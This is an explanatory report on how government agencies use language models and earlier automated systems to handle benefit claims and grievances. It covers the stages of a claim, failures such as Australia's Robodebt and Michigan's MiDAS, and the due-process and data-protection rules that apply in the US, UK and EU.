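# Oversight of Language Models That Handle Citizens' Claims Against the State

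## How a claim is decided and where language models now take part

A claim is a request that the state grant, continue or restore something the law may entitle a person to, such as unemployment benefit, food assistance or asylum. Officials decide a very large number of claims. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that American government agencies decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined. For decades officials worked from paper files, and later with programs that apply fixed rules. More recently, agencies have begun to place large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, between the claimant and the official or rule that decides the claim. A model in that position is a language model intermediary. It may answer a claimant's questions, sort complaints, summarise evidence or draft a ruling, but an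 official usually makes the final decision.

Such a system needs safeguards that let a person find out what the agency decided and why, challenge the decision, and get a wrong one corrected. Where these safeguards belong depends on how a claim moves through an agency.

### The steps of a claim

Unemployment insurance in the United States is a good example because its steps are well documented and several states have tried using language models for it. Federal law sets the broad conditions, and each state writes its own detailed rules and runs its own program. Joan Pruitt, an invented claimant, is a night packer in a warehouse. She quits after months of complaining that her shift is understaffed and the loading bay is unsafe.

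Joan first makes an enquiry. State laws allow benefits to people who quit for certain reasons, but she has heard that people who quit get nothing. She can look at the agency's website, ring its call centre or type a question into its chatbot. Many people in her position go no further. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that only a quarter of unemployed Americans applied for benefits in 2022, and that most of those who did not apply believed they were ineligible.

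Joan does apply. To qualify, she must have earned enough during a set earlier period and lost the job through no fault of her own. Checking the first requirement is mostly arithmetic on wage records. For the second, the agency asks the warehouse for its account, and the warehouse replies that she walked out for no reason.

The two stories conflict, so an adjudicator, the official who decides the claim, has to establish the facts. The US Department of Labor's *Employment Security Manual Part V Section 6013* (2005) requires the agency to seek out information and forbids it to pass that duty to the claimant or the employer. If the employer's version differs from Joan's on essential points, the agency must tell her so and let her add to her own. The manual also distinguishes evidence, such as the fact that a worker destroyed a machine, from conclusions, such as that he committed misconduct. In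 Joan's case, the adjudicator needs to know when she complained, to whom, and what the warehouse did about it, and getting answers can take weeks.

An adjudicator then decides the claim. The law leaves adjudicators some discretion to judge how a rule applies to a case, such as whether thin staffing and a dangerous loading bay amount to good cause for quitting. Adjudicators use that discretion differently. Magesh and colleagues cite research on "benefits roulette", in which the outcome may depend more on who handles the file than on its contents.

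If the adjudicator refuses Joan's claim, the agency must send her a written notice that gives the decision, the reasons for it, how to challenge it and the number of days she has to respond. Under the manual, the reasons must be specific to her, so the agency has to state the facts it relied on and not just write "voluntary quit". It must also keep a written record of the facts it considered.

Some states allow or require a claimant to ask the agency to review its decision before she appeals. This internal review is often called redetermination. After this review, or directly if none is required, the claimant can appeal to a single official who took no part in the original decision. Depending on the state, this official is called a referee, an examiner or an administrative law judge. The Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development describes the official as a state-employed attorney who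 runs the hearing, "makes sure the facts are brought out" and issues a written decision. Most states add a second stage of appeal, usually before a three-member board, and all allow a further appeal to the courts.

Time limits for the first appeal are short, ranging from 5 to 30 days in the US Department of Labor's *Appeals*, an undated survey of state laws. California allows 30, according to CUIAB's *Appeal Process*, a guide from the state's appeals board. Delay also affects the two sides unequally. Payments continue while an employer appeals an agency's finding that a claimant is eligible, but a claimant whom the agency has refused waits without the money.

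### How a grievance differs

A grievance is a complaint that a public body failed to act, acted badly or gave poor service. If Joan had rung the agency every day for a month and nobody had picked up, her complaint about that would be a grievance. It would have no eligibility test and lead to no ruling on what the law entitles her to. Somebody would have to investigate and, if the complaint was sound, act on it.

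India runs one of the largest systems of this kind, a single national portal. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026), a citizen registers a complaint, the software routes it to the responsible office, and officials have 21 days to resolve it. A call centre then asks whether the citizen is satisfied, and a dissatisfied citizen can appeal to a designated authority, which has 30 days. In one of the government's examples, a man complained about a dangerous stretch of highway in Rajkot, and within four days the authorities had put up barricades and warning signs and posted traffic marshals.

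Some messages are both a complaint about service and a claim. "My payments stopped and nobody will tell me why" is a complaint about the lack of an explanation and may also be a claim to have the payments restored. If an office handles it only as a complaint, it can apologise and close the file while the payments remain stopped and the deadline for an appeal passes.

### Fixed rules, language models and retrieval

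North Carolina's unemployment system is a clear example of a program that applies fixed rules. It checks each new claim against a list of problems that people wrote in advance, such as too little wage history. If it finds none, it pays the claim; otherwise, it sends the claim to staff. The same facts always give the same result, and an auditor can in principle trace a wrong result to the rule that caused it.

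Developers train a language model, which contains no such list, on an enormous quantity of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. They then train it further to follow instructions and give useful answers. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Newer models also write out intermediate reasoning and can call on other programs, such as a calculator, but they still generate text in this way. The text is fluent and often right, but nothing in the procedure itself checks it against the state's benefit rules, so an invented earnings threshold can look just like a real one. Such an error, a statement with no basis in the model's sources, is called a fabrication.

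Retrieval reduces the problem. Before the model answers, a search program looks through a chosen set of documents, such as the state's claimant handbook, and adds the most relevant passages to the model's input. The model can then follow the current official wording and cite it. The search may still miss the right passage or return an outdated one, and the model may misstate the right passage even when the search finds it.

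Language models appeal to agencies because the models can work with ordinary prose. A fixed rule can settle whether Joan earned enough, but it can do very little with three paragraphs about a loading bay.

### The roles models now hold

The adviser works at the enquiry stage, before there is a claim to decide. When Ho and colleagues audited American unemployment agencies' chatbots for their 2025 article, Indiana's chatbot composed its own answers to questions about a person's eligibility, while the others worked more like an FAQ page, with replies staff had written in advance.

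Sorting matters most for grievances, where the first task is to find the right office. In May 2026, India's government launched a voice chatbot called Samadhan Didi that identifies the ministry, department and category a spoken complaint belongs to.

A summariser condenses a long file for the official deciding the claim. The UK Home Office has piloted a tool that summarises asylum interview transcripts for the staff who decide those cases.

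A language model used as a drafter comes closest to the decision, though what it drafts varies. In Colorado, Magesh and colleagues built a system that drafts fact-finding questions for adjudicators and tested it on past cases. Nevada's employment agency has gone further and contracted with Google for a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals for a referee to approve, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

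These roles can overlap in a single product. Nevada's tool must process the hearing evidence and the relevant law before it produces a ruling, so an error in that processing carries over into the ruling.

### Why agencies want them

The main reason is delay. Under federal rules, states should make at least 87% of first unemployment payments within two or three weeks, depending on the state. The national average was 75.4% in the year to March 2025, according to the North Carolina Office of the State Auditor's *First Unemployment Benefit Payment Follow-Up* (2026), down from 88.3% five years earlier. North Carolina made 28% of its first payments late between July 2024 and November 2025, and about 6,000 people there waited more than 70 days.

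Appeals can also pile up after an agency introduces new software. Massachusetts had more than 12,000 appeals awaiting a decision in December 2025, nearly nine times as many as a year before, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *Despite improvement, Mass. unemployment system remains one of the worst*. The backlog followed the introduction of a new computer system in May 2025, which staff had to learn to use. A rise in claims does not explain it, because claims that year were at their lowest since 2019. First payments have since recovered. The state's labour secretary told lawmakers that nearly 85% of eligible claims were paid within 35 days in January 2026, up from 48% in October, according to Worcester Business Journal's *Lawmakers still flooded with complaints about administration of unemployment benefits*.

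Hiring more staff is slow to help. Ho and colleagues report that formal training for a new adjudicator takes six to eight weeks and that many need far longer to feel competent. When California took on extra staff early in the pandemic, experienced officials had to stop and train them, and some tasks took two to five times as long as before. Federal funding for running the state schemes also fell by about a third in real terms between 2010 and 2019.

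Agencies have room to improve the accuracy of the existing process as well as its speed. The Department of Labor audits a sample of each state's eligibility decisions every quarter, and reviewers deduct points for poor fact-finding, misapplied law and inadequate explanations. From 2010 to 2019, states met the acceptable standard only 52% of the time. That record is part of the baseline, meaning the performance of the process that a model would join or replace.

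It is less certain that automation delivers the savings. In 2021, Connecticut introduced a rule-based bot to prepare food-assistance renewals for staff, and the average number of days to a decision went up. Officials there thought workers repeated the bot's work because poor training had left them distrustful of it. Days to a decision is a crude measure because it includes time spent waiting for claimants to reply, but the case suggests that time saved on one task may not shorten the whole process by as much.

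### How a model that only assists can shape the outcome

Agencies often stress that a person makes the final decision. This is an important protection, but the person bases that decision on a file, and a language model may have helped determine what is in it.

The Colorado system works in two steps. One component compares the claimant's account with the employer's and proposes topics to follow up. The adjudicator picks from these, adding instructions if needed, and a second component drafts questions, which the adjudicator can edit, delete or add to. Suppose that for Joan's claim the proposed topics include staffing but not the loading bay. A busy adjudicator who accepts the list never asks about the bay, and Joan, who mentioned it once in passing, does not realise that it could decide her claim. The file then contains little besides a complaint about staffing, and a refusal reasonably follows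 from it. A reviewer who checks the decision against that record may find nothing wrong. Joan could raise the bay at an appeal hearing, but she is much more likely to do so if the notice makes clear that the agency considered only staffing.

An omission from a summary works in much the same way, except that anyone who reads the full file can still find the missing fact.

When a model drafts the ruling, the concern is over-reliance, which means following the model's output when it is wrong. A referee who starts from a finished, well-written ruling has to find a reason to depart from it. Ho and colleagues quote a former deputy director at the Department of Labor who was uneasy that officials under pressure to clear a backlog would only have to tick a box under a robot's recommendation. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that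 human reviewers might place too much trust in the tool's decisions. These are informed opinions, not measurements. Connecticut's workers made the opposite error, so a person's sign-off does not by itself establish how much weight the machine's output carried.

The enquiry stage may involve no official. If a chatbot gives Joan the impression that people who quit their jobs cannot claim, and she therefore does not apply, the agency has no file, sends no notice and makes no decision she could appeal. The US Department of Agriculture, which oversees food assistance, classes most benefits chatbots as low-risk, but Ho and colleagues note that it also warns that the chatbots may lead eligible people to believe they are ineligible.

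## What went wrong when welfare decisions were automated before

Some earlier attempts to automate welfare decisions with fixed formulas or statistical scores failed so badly that they led to public inquiries and court judgments, so the causes are unusually well documented. Four of the best known are Australia's Robodebt, Michigan's unemployment fraud system, the Dutch childcare benefits affair and Arkansas's home-care algorithm.

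### Robodebt and income averaging

In 2015, Australia's Department of Human Services began a scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on it in July 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints much of the commission's overview, which explains how the scheme worked.

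Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight. The tax office instead recorded the total an employer had paid someone over a period that could be as long as the financial year. A program compared that total with the department's record of the person's earnings, and if they did not match, the department told the person to explain the mismatch online. If the person did not reply, could not account for the mismatch or agreed with the employer's total, the program spread that total evenly across the fortnights of the period. If the averaged earnings would have reduced the person's benefit, the department treated the reduction as an overpayment and demanded the money back.

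In a hypothetical case, a man earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses his job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit, correctly reporting no earnings. His employer has told the tax office that he earned $26,000 that year. That averages $1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefit.

The size of the false debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose he received $500 a fortnight and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100. Imaginary earnings of $1,000 a fortnight would cut his entitlement by $450 a fortnight, or $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. The department also added a 10% penalty to debts, so it would demand $6,435 from him even though he owes nothing. The calculation uses the correct income for the year but gets its timing wrong, and by law his entitlement depended on when he earned the money.

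Deanna Amato, whose court case helped to end the scheme, worked full time for the first half of a financial year and then claimed a student payment. Peter Whiteford, who analysed official data for the royal commission, wrote on the blog Austaxpolicy that very few recipients with earnings had a stable income across the year, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment. More than 90% of recipients with variable income had periods when it differed from their average by over $100 a fortnight.

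Averaging earnings had a legitimate use. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), officials had previously used it only rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were regular. They had also reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. By late 2016 they were sending 20,000 letters a week.

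Under the older procedure, an official had to establish the debt, if necessary by requiring detailed pay records from the employer. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove it, with payslips up to five years old. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months, and some employers had closed. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online, and many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In pilots in 2015, about 60% of people did not respond, so the department could expect to average the income of most of those it pursued. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The debt notices did not explain the calculation.

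The department had evidence of the fault before the scheme began. Its own analysis in 2014 found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount an official reached by hand. Some of those people may still have owed money, but the method almost never gave the right figure. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

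People could appeal their debts to a tribunal, and some won. Tribunal members set debts aside because averaged income could not by itself prove what someone had earned, and a ruling of 8 March 2017 found the practice unlawful. The department did not appeal. It corrected individual debts as the tribunal directed but kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them. Tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, according to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023).

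The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, also looked into the scheme in 2017. His report raised no doubt about the scheme's legality, and ministers cited it for years as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. In August 2018 a law firm gave the Department of Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody had the opinion finalised or acted on it.

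Two women took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on averaging. That September the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal opinions, advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. In November the government settled the second case, brought by Amato, and the court declared that her averaged income could not prove a debt. The department also stopped raising debts on averaging alone, which it had done for more than four years.

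Published totals for Australia's Robodebt scheme differ because they count different things. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) counts about 433,000 people with debts based on income averaging. The government claimed at least $1.763 billion from them and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, gives 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Those figures probably cover every debt under the scheme, since a University of Wollongong article reports that averaging produced about 70% of the debts, or 567,000. The government conceded that about 470,000 of those were false.

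The scheme also lost money. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.8 billion, but the commission put the net cost at about $565 million. That was before a further settlement in 2025, which Carney puts at $548.5 million. In the Federal Court judgment on that settlement, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

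The most basic missing safeguard was a rule that the agency must have evidence about the legally relevant period before it demands money. Another was a requirement that, when a tribunal ruled against the method itself, the agency either appeal or apply the ruling to everyone affected. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing the tribunal's significant first-level rulings, letting independent experts examine the rules inside automated systems, and considering a body with power to audit those systems.

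### Michigan's fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but the accusation was more serious. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud by claimants and set penalties. In many cases, no staff member took part in the decision.

Employers reported wages by the quarter, while unemployment benefit is paid by the week. Suppose a woman earns $800 a week for six weeks, loses her job and claims benefit for the other seven weeks of the quarter. Her $4,800 averaged over 13 weeks is about $369 a week, so she appears to have worked through all seven weeks of her claim and concealed it. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging. Even accurate wage records alone could not have shown fraud, because fraud requires intent and a person can misreport earnings by mistake.

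The claimant again had to disprove the accusation. In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations that the program sent multiple-choice questionnaires, often to online accounts people no longer used, and found fraud if no answer came within ten days. Local television had been covering the problem for about a year when the state's Auditor General reported in April 2016. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) describes innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars, and says the Auditor General told the agency to explain more clearly to people why it was accusing them of fraud.

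Accounts of the harm often combine figures that belong to different groups. Ho and colleagues, for example, write that the system accused nearly 40,000 applicants with an error rate of 93%. Others say that it falsely accused more than 20,000. The agency's own count, in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), makes it possible to separate them:

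| Group | Cases | Result of the agency's review |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | More than 20,000 | Reviewed in 2016; the 93% error rate appears to belong here |
| Flagged by the computer, with some staff involvement | About 28,000 | 47.5% of the 14,454 cases reviewed by May 2017 reversed |
| Both groups | About 50,000, involving about 40,000 people | Review unfinished in May 2017 |

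The 40,000 figure therefore includes everyone accused in that period, rightly or wrongly. The 93% figure came from a state review of decisions made by computer alone, not from the Auditor General's audit. Michigan's press reported the review in December 2016. If it covered about 22,000 cases, 93% would be about 20,500, which matches the other common figure, more than 20,000 false accusations. If the remaining staff-assisted cases had been reversed at the same rate as those already reviewed, the agency would have reversed about 34,000 of the 50,000 cases, or roughly two-thirds.

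Staff involvement did not make the accusations reliable. It may have removed some errors, but the two groups could also have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between 93% and 47.5% does not measure the staff's effect.

Averaged wages accounted for 72% of the reversals. During its review, the agency reversed these cases unless the employer supplied a week-by-week breakdown, and it noted that employers were often hard to persuade. An unemployed person answering a questionnaire had little chance of getting records that a state agency had trouble obtaining. In another 15% of reversals, the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, and in 5% it found that it had never overpaid the person.

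The agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015, after 22 months. Michigan Public (2016) reported that Michigan congressman Sander Levin then pressed it to re-examine every accusation. According to Bridge Michigan, the state agreed to broad reforms in 2017 and paid $20 million in 2022 to settle a class action. The missing safeguard was an official who had to reach the claimant, present the evidence and consider the reply before finding fraud.

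### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the law and the way officials and judges interpreted it caused as much of the trouble as the software. The tax authority paid parents an advance towards childcare and settled the final amount later. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and for years officials treated this condition as all or nothing. A parent with an allowance of €10,000 who could prove only €900 of a €1,000 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. Under a proportionate rule, the parent would have repaid about a tenth of that.

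From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model to help choose which applications staff would examine, and one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that staff who received a high-scoring file did not learn why the model had picked it. They therefore had no specific suspicion to test. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of nationality data was unlawful and discriminatory. Other families came under suspicion through investigations of whole childcare agencies, so the model does not explain all of the harm.

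Parents had to produce complete paperwork, sometimes without knowing which document was missing. In early 2017 an in-house lawyer advised the tax authority to compensate one group of parents, and the National Ombudsman recommended the same that August. The Netherlands' highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), criticised lawmakers and judges as well as the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

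In this case, the official needed to know why the file had been selected, and needed discretion to demand a sum in proportion to the fault. Without that knowledge and discretion, a human reviewer could only confirm a harsh result. Someone outside the authority also needed to test whether the scoring singled out people by nationality.

### Arkansas's home-care algorithm

Arkansas pays carers to help disabled and elderly people wash, dress and eat at home. Until 2016 a nurse visited each person and used professional judgement to set their weekly hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to a long questionnaire and gave each group a fixed number of hours. Nurses still asked the questions but could no longer change the result.

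Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, as Colin Lecher reported in The Verge's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* (2018). The nurse could not tell her why. Litigation later revealed that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Many more people lost hours even where the software worked as intended, because the new groups it placed them in allowed less care.

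A recipient who appealed had to argue against a score that the state's own staff struggled to explain. The public had little chance to warn the state beforehand, because the state's notice of the rule change did not make clear that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgement. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the system on the people who had sued. A lower court ruled against the system in 2018, and the state replaced it at the start of 2019, three years after introducing it.

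An open consultation would have shown the plan to doctors and carers. Independent tests on known conditions could have caught the cerebral palsy error before anyone missed a bath or a meal because of it. The nurses also needed authority to override a score that was plainly wrong.

### How far the lessons apply to language models

Much of this applies equally to language models. An agency can put the burden of proof on the claimant, ignore a tribunal or act without legal authority, whatever software it uses. A language model might have made Australia's debt letters clearer, but the debts would still have been false.

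A fixed rule's errors are easier to find and correct because the rule treats the same facts alike. Anyone with a recipient's fortnightly income reports and annual total can repeat the Robodebt calculation and see the fault. That consistency also made a collective remedy practical. After one court case exposed the flaw in the method, the government could search its records for debts based on averaging and refund hundreds of thousands of people.

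A language model's answer depends on all the text it receives, including the wording. Suppose Joan Pruitt and a colleague both quit over the warehouse's loading bay. Joan writes that the bay "wasn't safe". Her colleague describes a pallet that nearly fell on him and gives the date he told the foreman. A model that summarises both files might keep his point and drop hers. The software may also choose among likely words partly at random, so a second run on Joan's file could include her point, and the supplier may replace the model a month later. To reconstruct what happened, the agency would need the exact input and output, the model's version and its settings.

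Scattered errors are also harder to catch. A manual check of a single Robodebt file with uneven earnings would have exposed the flaw. If a model randomly omits a decisive fact from 2% of its summaries, an auditor who checks 100 files has about a 13% chance of finding no omissions. An auditor who does find one may take it for an isolated mistake.

Ho and colleagues describe a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers and could not evict tenants for refusing to pay rent. The first mistake harms tenants and the second harms landlords, and they don't stem from a single written rule that a court could strike down. This makes a group challenge difficult, because the people affected would have to show a pattern across many conversations, most of which they have never seen. Ho and colleagues argue more generally that a few plaintiffs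 cannot keep mass benefits systems lawful, and that agencies must evaluate the systems themselves.

Both older automated systems and language models can make uniform and irregular errors. Robodebt's online system, for example, sometimes deleted income that people had declared, or counted wages twice when an employer's name did not match. A language model whose retrieval system holds last year's earnings threshold may give the wrong figure to everyone who asks, and staff can trace that error to one outdated document. Human performance is also poor. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 nearly half of refusals of food assistance in the United States involved an improper decision or inadequate notice.

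A language model is easier to test than an official, because an agency can run it on the same file a thousand times with the wording changed and count how often the answer changes. But this helps only if the agency runs the tests, and Robodebt went wrong even though its arithmetic was simple enough to check on paper. An agency using a language model must also save records from the first day, because no formula can later reconstruct the answer a particular claimant received.

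## Finding out which legal duties apply

Robodebt went ahead despite an early legal warning. An agency that plans to use a language model should settle the legal position before it buys or builds anything. Five questions cover most of it:

- Must the agency tell the person what it decided, and that a model took part?
- Must it hear the person's side before the decision takes effect?
- Must it give reasons?
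- Must a human make the decision?
- Must it offer an appeal?

The legal duties that apply differ by country and by task. Most arise only when an agency makes a decision, so if a chatbot's wrong advice discourages someone from applying, the agency may not have breached any of them, although it may be liable for the advice on other grounds.

### Notice and hearings in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government from taking a person's property without due process of law, meaning fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied that rule to welfare. New York City gave people a full hearing only after it had cut off their payments. The Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while waiting.

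The judgment also required that the recipient receive timely notice of the reasons and be able to speak at the hearing, present evidence, question witnesses against them and bring a lawyer. An impartial official must then decide using only the legal rules and the evidence from the hearing, and state the reasons and the evidence relied on. This limits what a model may contribute to a ruling. If a draft contains a factual claim that the model invented or absorbed in training, the ruling rests on something the recipient had no chance to answer.

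Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court required less. The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his medical reports and a questionnaire. He could have a full hearing afterwards, with back payments if he won, and the Court ruled that this was enough. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, it reasoned, and officials can usually judge medical evidence on paper. It gave three factors for deciding how much procedure is due:

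1. The private interest at stake, including how long the person may go without the benefit.
2. The risk that the present procedure will take the benefit away wrongly, and how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take.

Goldberg and Eldridge both concerned people who already received a benefit. The Supreme Court has never settled whether applicants have the same constitutional protection, though many lower courts have found that they do when the law obliges the agency to pay everyone who qualifies. Joan does not need that question settled, because federal unemployment law separately requires states to offer a fair hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose claim they deny.

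### Weighing the cost of an extra check

To see how the three factors work together, suppose a state agency uses a model to draft refusals of unemployment benefit. The agency issues 10,000 refusals a year, of which 800 (8%) are wrong. It is considering an extra check, in which an official would phone the claimant and reread the file before each refusal goes out. The check would cost $45 in staff time per case and catch half of the wrong refusals.

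The check would therefore cost $450,000 a year and prevent 400 wrongful refusals, or $1,125 each. Suppose also that three-quarters of wrongly refused people never appeal and lose $5,000 each, while the rest appeal, win and get their money late. The average permanent loss is then $3,750, so the 400 refusals would have cost claimants $1.5 million, more than three times the cost of the check.

More generally, the check is worth its cost when:

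error rate × share of errors caught × average loss > cost per check

Here the left side is 0.08 × 0.5 × $3,750, or $150, and the check costs $45. If the other figures stayed the same, the check would break even at an error rate of 2.4%. If the error rate stayed at 8% but officials trusted the drafts and caught only one error in ten, each check would prevent an average loss of $30, which is less than it costs.

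The agency could instead check only the refusals in which claimant and employer disagree. If there are 3,000 of these, containing 600 of the 800 errors, the check would cost $135,000 and prevent 300 wrongful refusals, at $450 each. That is 100 fewer than the full check would prevent. An agency that has not measured its error rate cannot make these calculations, which is one reason Ho and colleagues argue that due process requires evaluation.

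The arithmetic gives a $5,000 loss the same weight whether the person has savings or will be evicted, and it ignores the harm caused by late payment. The error rate could average 8% overall but be 25% among people who write in a second language. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the *Mathews* test neglects dignity and equality, and a person may reasonably want to be heard even when the claim will still be denied.

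The example does not count benefits paid to eligible people as a cost, because the law has already awarded them that money. An agency that counted every refusal as a saving would find almost any safeguard too expensive. Courts weigh the factors by judgement rather than by formula, and the court in *Mathews* warned that financial cost alone does not control the outcome.

### Federal rules for high-impact AI

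Federal agencies must also follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies operate. The memo sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or otherwise significant effect on matters such as a person's access to government services. AI is presumed to meet this definition if it is used as a principal basis for deciding claims for critical federal benefits, or whether someone remains eligible for them. An official who disagrees must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing.

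For high-impact uses, an agency must test the system beforehand, write an impact assessment that someone outside the development team reviews, monitor the results, train the staff who use it and provide human oversight. It must also offer people "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate", and may adapt an existing appeals process to do so. None of the minimum practices requires the agency to tell a person that AI took part in their case. The memo mentions notice to individuals only for small pilots, which are otherwise largely exempt.

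These rules also apply only to federal agencies, so they could cover a Social Security disability claim but not Joan's, which a state decides. They create no rights for the public, so a claimant cannot sue an agency for ignoring them. They would not cover a scheme like Robodebt, because their definition of AI excludes programs that follow only rules written by people. A chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations, but the agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

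Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses as not high-impact, which exempted them. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Department of Homeland Security, which handles asylum claims, had not published an updated inventory. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's revised policy in October gave its chief AI officer power to waive any requirement in its AI directive, even the list of prohibited uses. A claimant therefore has a stronger legal basis in due process, or in the statute that governs the benefit, than in the memo.

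### Discretion and delegation in the United Kingdom

British courts have two older doctrines that apply to automated decisions. One forbids an official to fetter a discretion, which means applying a policy so rigidly that no individual case can change the result. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), a company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and applied for an investment grant. The Board refused because it did not pay grants on items costing less than £25, and each cylinder cost about £20. The House of Lords upheld the refusal. It held that a public body may have such a rule as long as it will listen to anyone with something new to say. If a model always drafts refusals for a certain type of claim and officials never depart from them, the officials may be fettering their discretion even though nobody wrote the rule down.

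The other doctrine, on delegation, is that a person given a power by Parliament cannot pass it to someone else without legal authority. Courts have long accepted that civil servants may decide on a minister's behalf, because the minister answers to Parliament for them, but that reasoning is hard to extend to software.

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefits decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. The section does not cover asylum decisions, and it leaves open how much the officer must understand or check. In 1998 an officer could be responsible for a program by making sure it applied the written rules correctly, but nobody can inspect a language model in that way. The barristers' magazine Counsel argues that decisions from a fully automated process with little human oversight may indicate a lack of the responsibility the Act presumes.

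The rights to reasons and to an appeal are clearer. Benefits regulations entitle claimants to a written explanation of any decision that they can appeal. Public bodies must also have "due regard" to equality. Counsel thinks the Department for Work and Pensions would struggle to show that it had met this duty if it could not explain how a system reached its result.

Finding out that a system was involved is harder. The department uses a machine-learning model to score the fraud risk of requests for advance payments, and staff review those with high scores. In September 2025, a register kept by the Public Law Project, a legal charity, listed nine automated tools in welfare administration. It rated six of them low on transparency and none high.

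Data protection law also gives people rights against some automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. The new articles apply to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are taken with "no meaningful human involvement". In most cases an organisation may now make such decisions if it tells the person about them and lets the person comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

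Decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, remain more restricted. An organisation can automate them fully only with the person's explicit consent or under a stricter test that includes substantial public interest. Many disability claims would fall into this group. The government may make regulations defining meaningful human involvement, so an agency needs to check any current regulations as well as the Act.

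### Automated decisions in the European Union

The EU GDPR still has the original Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions cover contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by EU or national law. Public agencies mostly rely on the last of these, and the authorising law must include suitable safeguards. The right to a hearing and an appeal against a benefits decision comes mainly from each country's administrative law.

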